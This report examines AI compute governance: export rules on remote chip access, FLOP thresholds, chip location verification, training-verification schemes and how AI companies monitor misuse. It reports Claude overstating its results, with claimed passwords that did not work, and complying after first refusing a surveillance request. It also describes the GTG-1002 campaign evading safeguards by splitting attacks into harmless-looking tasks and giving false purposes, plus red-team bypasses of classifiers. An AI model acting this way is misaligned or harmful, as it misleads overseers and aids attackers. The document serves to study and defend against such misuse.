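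VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The rule's legal basis is also seriously disputed within American law. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet fell outside export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by late November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS believed it needed a new law, and questions whether it has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

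BIS has in effect replied that it already had this power. Since 2023 its rules have restricted chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China, and it now interprets this to cover chips installed elsewhere mainly to serve such a company. Under that interpretation, some past rentals were illegal. BIS is encouraging companies to report themselves if a covered company bought the capacity or used more than half of it.

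BIS's case looks strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre it knows will serve a Chinese company, because export controls have long depended on how the buyer will use the goods. The case looks weaker when an operator's chips are already abroad and the operator only rents out time on them. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

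The rule's authorship is also odd. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. This doesn't make the rule unlawful, but WilmerHale takes it as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule, and BIS has to enforce it.

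### What 12 million units can train

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, which fit in five cabinets.

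TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, whereas most laws and proposals about dangerous models use the total FLOP used in training. Comparing the two requires an assumption about how long the chips run. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform $750 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second.

| Training compute | Where the figure has been used | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
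| $10^{23}$ FLOP | President Biden's 2023 executive order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | About 4 days |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | The European Union's AI Act, as grounds for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | About a year |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | President Biden's 2023 executive order, for other models | About a decade |

A customer just above the BIS threshold therefore has far too little compute to train a leading general model in a useful time. A low threshold makes sense for denying compute to China, because many medium-sized clusters add up to a lot of compute. If it were used to detect frontier training, it would flag many companies that were only running finished models or fine-tuning small ones. It would also be too high to catch the training of a specialised biological model, since a customer with a tenth as many chips could reach $10^{23}$ FLOP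 in about six weeks.

American export controls also briefly used total FLOP. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 but never enforced it. The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The November rule formally abolished that control and replaced a much looser limit on hardware, which would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

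### Telling training from inference

A provider that wants to apply a FLOP threshold can begin with its billing records. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time gives the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations on 16-bit numbers, or about twice that on 8-bit numbers. Both totals are below a threshold of $10^{25}$, so the provider can rule this customer out without examining the job.

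The provider has to work out whether customers who could have crossed the threshold were training a model or running one. It can often do this from metadata, the records of how the machines behaved, without reading the customers' code or data.

In a typical large training run, each chip works on its own share of the data, then they all exchange results before starting the next step, which produces regular bursts of traffic between them. The cluster runs near full load day and night for weeks and sends little data outside. It also periodically writes a very large file to storage, because developers save copies of the unfinished model in case a machine fails.

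Unlike training, inference for the public involves requests that arrive from outside at irregular times. Small groups of chips process these requests separately, and the load rises and falls with users' daily routines. These patterns would remain visible even if the customer used confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the protected part of the chip that processes it.

The patterns overlap in important cases. A company that uses a finished model to process millions of stored documents may run its chips steadily all night with no users. A climate simulation, like a training run, makes many chips exchange results at regular intervals. In reinforcement learning, a common method for improving reasoning models, the model generates many answers and the developer's software then adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were, so a single job alternates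 between inference and training. A provider would do better to treat its classification as a reason to ask the customer about the job than as proof that the customer has lied.

Metadata also can't show what the model is for. Someone who needs to know that must ask the developer, test the model or inspect the training data, and each of these requires the customer to disclose more than the provider's ordinary records contain.

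### Split jobs, cheaper models and private clusters

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. In compute structuring, a customer similarly splits a training job so that each part stays under a threshold.

A provider can look for a training run split across accounts or jobs by adding up each beneficial owner's compute over several months. It can also compare the metadata of accounts that seem unrelated. But many honest customers divide their work to get lower prices or because no single provider has enough chips free. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers do this for ordinary reasons and five do it to hide a training run. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag four or five of the customers hiding a run and 50 of the others. Precision would be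 only about 8%, but an official could telephone all the flagged firms in a week, which would be impossible with the 1.2 million flagged chatbot users in the earlier example.

A job is harder to identify when it is divided among several providers, because each has only part of the record. A regulator could combine the records, as the November rule does in a limited way by counting linked data centres together. The regulator would then hold a detailed account of which companies were building what and how fast. That account would be valuable to spies and competitors, and would raise constitutional objections in the United States.

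RAND, an American research organisation, found in June 2025 that FLOP thresholds alone fail to capture some capable models. One reason is distillation from a stronger model. Developers can also let a finished model work for longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding to the FLOP used in training.

Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take about $3 \times 10^{24}$ in five years, and 750 H100s could train it in four months. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, as Egan and Heim's adjustable version would allow, but each reduction would make it apply to more universities, hospitals and small companies. The share of flagged customers who posed any danger would probably fall.

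A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check it. The seller, the builders and the electricity company will know that something large is there if the cluster has 29,000 chips. But five cabinets of chips fit in an ordinary room, so monitoring them would depend on sales records or on the chips themselves, for example through NVIDIA's software for reporting a chip's location.

Smuggled chips are even harder to track. The Institute for Progress estimated that they provided about 22% of China's AI compute in 2026, nearly as much as remote access. Some people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small operators with only Chinese customers may now prefer to drop out of official view and smuggle their chips into China. A provider can cut off a rented chip and tell investigators who was using it, but it can do neither once the chip has been smuggled away. The November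 rule could therefore reduce China's total compute but leave the United States knowing less about how Chinese companies use the rest.

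## Verifying where AI chips are and what they do

A seller can easily lose track of a chip after delivery, and smugglers depend on this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a typical scheme in which a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that NVIDIA calls smuggling "a nonfactor" and says recent court cases revealed diversion of less than half of one percent. That figure excludes any smuggling that investigators did not detect.

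### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation is little help in finding these chips, because its signals are too weak to get inside a data centre and are easy to fake. Researchers propose timing how quickly a chip replies to a message instead:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, known as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number using a secret key that its manufacturer built into the hardware.
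3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The verifier converts this time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, or an accomplice near the server could send back an old reply. The distance follows from

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the signal and $t$ the round-trip time. The verifier divides by two because the signal travels in both directions. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, a signal moving at the speed of light could have covered 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer, since a smuggler could use a radio link that is faster than fibre.

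Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, the island in China's far south, is more than 1,800 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is in neither Hainan nor mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive the reply in under a millisecond to rule out China, which leaves the chip little time to compute its signature.

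A commentary in the Washington Examiner points out that an attacker can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so interference enlarges the area where the chip might be. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of smuggling, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. Verifiers can reduce false alarms by repeating the test and using several landmarks.

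All of this assumes that the secret key is still inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could put it on a computer in Malaysia, near the landmark, while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Even a genuine reply locates the chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish most countries but not neighbouring data centres. The check also can't show who is using the chip. Chips in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting them, which is why the American government wrote a separate rule on remote access.

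Inspectors can resolve some of the doubtful cases. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes site visits as effective but expensive, and warns that a data centre's operator could use AI to fake a video inspection. CSET concluded that timing checks are more cost-effective than inspections and would work best alongside a few inspections.

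### Fleet Intelligence and attestation

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location for audits by BIS. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A year earlier NVIDIA had presented the software as an optional service and said that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology.

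To use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, customers install a program on their servers that sends NVIDIA information about each chip's power use, temperature, workload and faults. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations only, the program also performs attestation, in which the chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it is running. NVIDIA says its own service compares the signed measurements with the values expected from an unaltered chip, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100 but can't attest it. However, researchers have demonstrated a timing check of location on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as reference points.

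NVIDIA's technical introduction covers attestation in some detail but doesn't explain how the service determines location. In 2025 an NVIDIA official said the software would estimate location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, as TRT World reported.

The figure of 100,000 chips comes from NVIDIA, which gave no total from which to calculate a share. The company also did not say when the requirement would start or which models it would cover. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

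A smuggler could switch off the reporting software. Investigators could then look for registered chips that stop reporting, but chips also stop reporting when they break or their owners move them. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers take 500 of 100,000 registered chips in a month and that 2% of the others stop reporting for ordinary reasons. About 2,500 chips would stop reporting, and only about a fifth of them would have been smuggled. Investigators could narrow the search by looking for chips that stop reporting together, because faults are usually scattered, while smugglers sometimes ship 10,000 chips at once. Smugglers who took a few chips at a time would be much harder to notice.

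### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory for American chip companies. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip itself, according to Infobae. Under the bill as introduced, exporters would also have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere unauthorised or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism.

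By July 2026 senators planned to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was still not law in early December because Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

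In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's main American trade association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. The November announcement makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is impossible, but it is still unknown whether tracking would work worldwide against well-funded smugglers.

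The direct costs appear small. Transformer reports that IAPS estimated a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 a year each, plus a firmware update costing less than $1 million. The servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year, roughly the price of 300 advanced chips. These figures leave out the work for customers and resellers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports an interview with an executive at one reseller, who said that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the recent export rules. He said he would accept Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

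Lost sales could matter more. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears a similar shift towards Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper for the bill from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that without tracking, officials would have to block sales to whole regions to stop smuggling. That is a good argument if tracking replaces wider restrictions, but so far tracking has come with new licence requirements for Malaysia and Singapore.

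Security specialists disagree about whether tracking would make chips easier to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a flaw in the tracking mechanism could reveal where sensitive government and military chips are, or let an attacker disable them. The main precedent it cites is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages. A researcher found a serious design flaw in that access mechanism within a year. Supporters reply that a timing check needs no access to the chip's data and can use attestation features that cloud providers already rely on.

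The comparison with Clipper is therefore weak, but the worry about flaws is reasonable, because monitoring software has already exposed some of its users' equipment. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding monitoring information from more than 12,000 chips openly accessible on the internet. Some of the chips appeared to be in China, including 32 of NVIDIA's advanced B300s. Lava cautioned that it had judged location by internet address, which a customer can disguise by routing traffic through another country. Lava had also found a flaw that let outsiders crash the monitoring tool, which is a separate product from Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA fixed the flaw.

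China objects that tracking could hide a backdoor, a secret way for the United States to enter or control a system. Its cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about this, and NVIDIA denied that any such feature exists. The bill's supporters say it "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The clause they quote is narrower, because it only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. The original bill also required officials to study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips.

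Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring advanced chips to verify an operating licence before going online. The think tank IAPS had already suggested in its 2024 report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, that regulators might one day use separate on-chip controls to lock or slow chips in restricted places. A foreign buyer who accepts that today's software has no kill switch could still reasonably worry that the next update will add one.

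### Checking what a chip has computed

A chip's location does not show whether it is training a dangerous model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that would let a government, or another country under a treaty, confirm that nobody had used large numbers of chips for a training run that broke agreed rules.

While a chip is in use, its firmware would occasionally take a snapshot of the model's weights and store a hash, a short code computed from them. Changing the weights would change the hash, but nobody could work out the weights from the hash. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the unfinished model. An inspector would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which run had produced each one.

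A developer could fake a record of innocent training, so the inspector would test the record. On computers that both sides trusted, the inspector would load one saved copy of the model, repeat the next segment of training and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Repeating a few segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. The inspector would also check that the record accounts for the hashes found on the chips.

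The sampling works well for detecting large projects. If a country has a million registered chips and a secret run uses 10,000 of them, 1% of the chips carry evidence. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a probability of $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of picking at least one of them. For a secret run on 100 chips, the probability falls to about 3%. The scheme also needs a reliable register, because inspectors can't sample smuggled chips they don't know about.

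| Part of the scheme | What it needs | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Logging snapshots on the chip | Firmware that the chip's owner can't alter | Proposed |
| Repeating segments of training | Complete records and computers that both sides trust | Prototypes on small models |
| Sampling chips | A register of owners and a right to inspect | Inspections exist, but no complete international register does |

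Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Small differences can grow over many steps, and an inspector who allows for them gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), obtained identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip by controlling the rounding. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in leading models.

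A developer might also leave some of the training data out of the record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests for this that rely partly on a model's tendency to remember data it has seen recently. The tests caught every previously published attack they were tried against, but they might miss a new one.

Under an international agreement, China would be reluctant to rely on reports from chips that an American company designed, and neither China nor the United States would want the other's inspectors to copy its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks et al., 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent methods, so that a country would have to defeat several at once to cheat safely. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely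 on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. But many of the devices don't yet exist or haven't been seriously tested against attack, so a treaty signed now would depend heavily on inspectors and informants. Cryptographic techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs might eventually let a developer show that it had followed a rule without revealing the model.

### Data centres and personal devices

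Tracking a data-centre chip intrudes much less on privacy than tracking a person. The chip stays in one building, belongs to a company and may serve thousands of customers, so knowing its position to within 50 miles reveals almost nothing about any of them. Someone's phone goes with them to a clinic, a place of worship and a friend's house, so a few days of its movements can reveal their illness, religion and relationships.

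The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location also reveals less than the power records data-centre operators already keep, which could show when a company is training a model. That is true of a check that only measures timing, but Fleet Intelligence also collects power and workload data, so NVIDIA's requirement lets it learn more about its customers' business than an anti-smuggling check needs.

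The comparison would fail if controls reached consumer devices, and the line between controlled chips and consumer products is already unclear. The United States has restricted exports of the RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for video games, since 2023. A tracking law that covered every export-controlled chip could therefore reach home computers. The chip's serial number could identify the buyer, and its reports would show when that person was at home and using the computer. A timing check accurate to 50 miles wouldn't reveal a visit to a clinic, but satellite positioning could. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, notes that laptops and phones can use it. A student whose laptop stops reporting may not know why an official is calling and, unlike a cloud company, has no staff to answer a false alarm.

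The security benefit would also be much smaller. A gaming card about a sixth as fast as an H100 would take roughly 50,000 years to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, and partly for this reason Shavit designed his scheme to leave consumer devices alone. But a gaming card can run a small open-weight model, and its location wouldn't show whether the owner was asking for help with homework or with a pathogen. To find that out, a monitor would have to inspect how the owner was using the computer.

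## How AI companies look for misuse of their models

Leading AI developers now have software that checks conversations with their models as they happen. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists this real-time monitoring among the precautions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took against biological misuse in 2025.

### One conversation through the pipeline

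Suppose a graduate student asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, why a virus has stopped growing in her laboratory. Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse clearly dangerous requests, but this one looks ordinary, so Claude starts to answer.

A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, estimates whether an exchange with the model is dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial conversations based on a "constitution", a written description of what it allows and forbids. The classifiers are therefore best at finding harms that somebody thought of in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and says that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

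*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's newer system handles questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the conversation so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a danger score. The system averages this score over recent words so that one alarming word doesn't stop the whole answer.

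Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe takes almost no extra computation. According to the paper, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a small language model examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

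$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher $z$ means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful, and if $z_{\text{final}}$ is too high, the system stops the answer. Combining the probe with a separate classifier works better than using either alone, probably because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A second review needs this kind of independence to raise precision.

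The student will most likely get her answer. If she doesn't, one blocked question reveals very little about her, so companies also look at what an account does over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that secretly used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was visible only in the operation as a whole.

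An account's history can also change how the model responds to a user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is milder than a ban, so it is easier to justify on weak evidence. But a flagged biologist may find the model less helpful without knowing why.

Human investigators handle the cases that seem to need a judgment about purpose. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. Investigators found a platform serving dozens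 of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other affected AI companies and government authorities. The ban disrupted the work, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

### What the companies keep

Investigators can reconstruct an account's history only if the company has stored it. The public rules on storage are hard to follow, partly because companies keep conversations for several purposes. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on customers' conversations by default, and some kept conversations indefinitely. Some let users opt out of training and others did not.

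These policies often lacked essential information about what the companies did with the data. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents. Users would have had trouble finding out how long a company might keep a deleted conversation, or which employees could open it. King and colleagues also point out that people reveal more in a conversation than in a search query, and that they upload documents, pictures and recordings.

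For safety monitoring, a company could keep flagged conversations longer than others and let only a small team read them. Keeping all conversations that long would help an investigator who identifies a suspect late, but it would also create a large archive of private details, such as illnesses, quarrels and business plans, that thieves could steal or the company could use in training.

### How well the biological classifiers work

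The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own system, so they are self-reported. Anthropic ran the new classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

Anthropic measured how well the system stops attacks by paying outside testers to try to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

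| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real queries refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, which checks questions and answers separately | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that checks both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

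The fall in cost is the clearest result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reported that an earlier version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the older system in the table added the same amount, the newest one adds less than 1%, though the two papers may not have measured the same version. At that cost, a company has little financial reason to leave its biological classifiers switched off.

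The improvement in security is less certain. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. If the new system were no better and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards during the series. No tester in the final round found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the reward programme did find such methods against the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

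None of these figures is the sensitivity that Bayes' rule requires. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts, roughly 1.4% succeeded when the probe was the only classifier. That doesn't mean the probe detects 98.6% of real plotters, because some attempts would have failed anyway and a real plotter might behave differently from a paid tester.

In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of systems, the rate of wrongful refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. They also compare the 0.050% with a rate of 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger, at almost nine-tenths. But the 0.38% is the increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, or only 19 conversations.

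Nobody has published how many of the refused queries were dangerous. Dangerous requests are presumably very rare, so most refusals are probably mistakes, and the 0.05% refusal rate is close to the false positive rate per query. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them. A virologist may have a query refused every week, while someone planning a holiday will almost never have one refused. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

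Companies have published less about how well they detect cyber misuse. OpenAI says it combines model refusals, classifiers and later investigation. It says that with GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that examine the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. Its Astra overview doesn't give their detection rate or the rate of wrongful refusals. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model is exceeding its authority, but says only that this has a "significant compute cost".

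Cyber misuse is probably harder to classify than requests about known weapons. A company's security staff and a criminal may ask for the same test of the same program. Only the staff have the owner's permission, and the text of the request usually doesn't show that.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

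The group used software to divide each attack into small technical tasks and pass them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators had given Claude a false account of the work's purpose. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, Claude was receiving thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person can type or read. It also took in far more data than it produced, which Anthropic took as confirmation that Claude was sorting through stolen files.

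Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and warning affected organisations. That is fast for an investigation, but the attack was faster. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a victim's database, and the human operator reviewed the results in five to 20 minutes. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active before September, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the campaign went undetected. Banning the first account at once might have stopped some thefts, but it could also have alerted the group before investigators had found its other accounts.

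Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. Some outside security researchers doubted this figure when it was published. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but did not publish a calculation that others could check. The company also left out the network addresses and file signatures that would have let other defenders search their own systems for the same group.

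Claude also frequently overstated what it had found, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Its large share of the tasks therefore doesn't show that it did a large share of the successful work. The evidence for the attack itself seems stronger than the evidence for how independently Claude ran it, but the case for monitoring depends mainly on the attack having happened.

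### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and for many of the cyber cases it includes technical details that other defenders can use. It also shows that serious groups will risk using a commercial model even though its maker can watch them. The users included a group whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation, and officials who apparently worked for Chinese police and state security.

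Those Chinese users show that misuse can continue for some time before anyone stops it. Anthropic says Claude refused one surveillance request but complied when the user tried again. In another case it complied across many sessions without any intervention.

A count of disrupted operations can't show how many went unnoticed, and a rising count may only mean better detection. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so the cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of them involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards, but part of the reason may be that the general public can't use Mythos, or that some misuse of Fable remains undetected.

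A company can estimate how many cases it has missed by searching the same records with two independent methods and comparing the results. Suppose that classifiers find 40 malicious accounts, investigators find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The investigators found half of the accounts that the classifiers caught. If they also found half of the accounts that the classifiers missed, there are 60 malicious accounts in total. The two methods found 50 of these between them, so both missed ten. This estimate would be too low if the most careful users evaded both methods.

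Anthropic has begun to do this kind of second search. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states that it considers adversaries, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the efforts its classifiers had already flagged.

The biological cases in the report also show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. In two of the five cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that might become medicines or weapons. The classifier let nearly all of this through by design, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic later banned these accounts for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, so a ban does not necessarily mean that a user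 was dangerous.

Other companies investigate misuse too. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention since early 2025 to attempts to copy its models' abilities, and that Google published a report on the same problem in 2026. But all three choose what to disclose about their own products, and they have commercial reasons to look vigilant and, in the case of copying, to portray their competitors as thieves. An outside auditor could test their claims by examining a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts, though this would further reduce users' privacy.

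### Proving who you are

A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question, so some companies decide what to allow partly based on who the user is. Under tiered access, anyone can use the ordinary service, but only people and organisations the company approves can use stronger biological or cyber capabilities. Applicants might have to give their legal name, show that they work for a recognised laboratory or security firm, and explain their project.

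Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. It concluded from its five biological cases that "trusted user programs" are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a classifier can't determine intent from a technical question that an honest scientist would phrase the same way. Independent evidence about the user is therefore worth having.

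Yet a verified scientist can work on a weapon, sometimes without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have passed an identity check and answered every question about their purpose honestly.

Criminal groups have also tried to reach restricted models through the suppliers, testers and trusted users who already have access. One attacker in Anthropic's report worked for a month using only credentials stolen from paying customers. An identity check on an account's owner does not detect a stranger using the account, and the owner may come under suspicion for what the stranger does.

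The main drawback for honest users is that they lose anonymity. Without a check, an AI company may know only a user's email address and payment method. After a check, it can attach a legal name and an employer to every question that person asks. A government scientist who wants to understand a suspected laboratory accident might decide not to ask. Independent researchers, people at little-known universities and anyone in a country the company doesn't serve may also find it harder to qualify.

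A company could reduce the drawbacks of identity checks by requiring them only for capabilities that seem dangerous, storing identity documents separately from conversations, and letting rejected applicants appeal. Requiring a passport for everyday uses such as homework help would give the company much more information about its customers, but very little of it would be about attackers.

### Use that the developer cannot see

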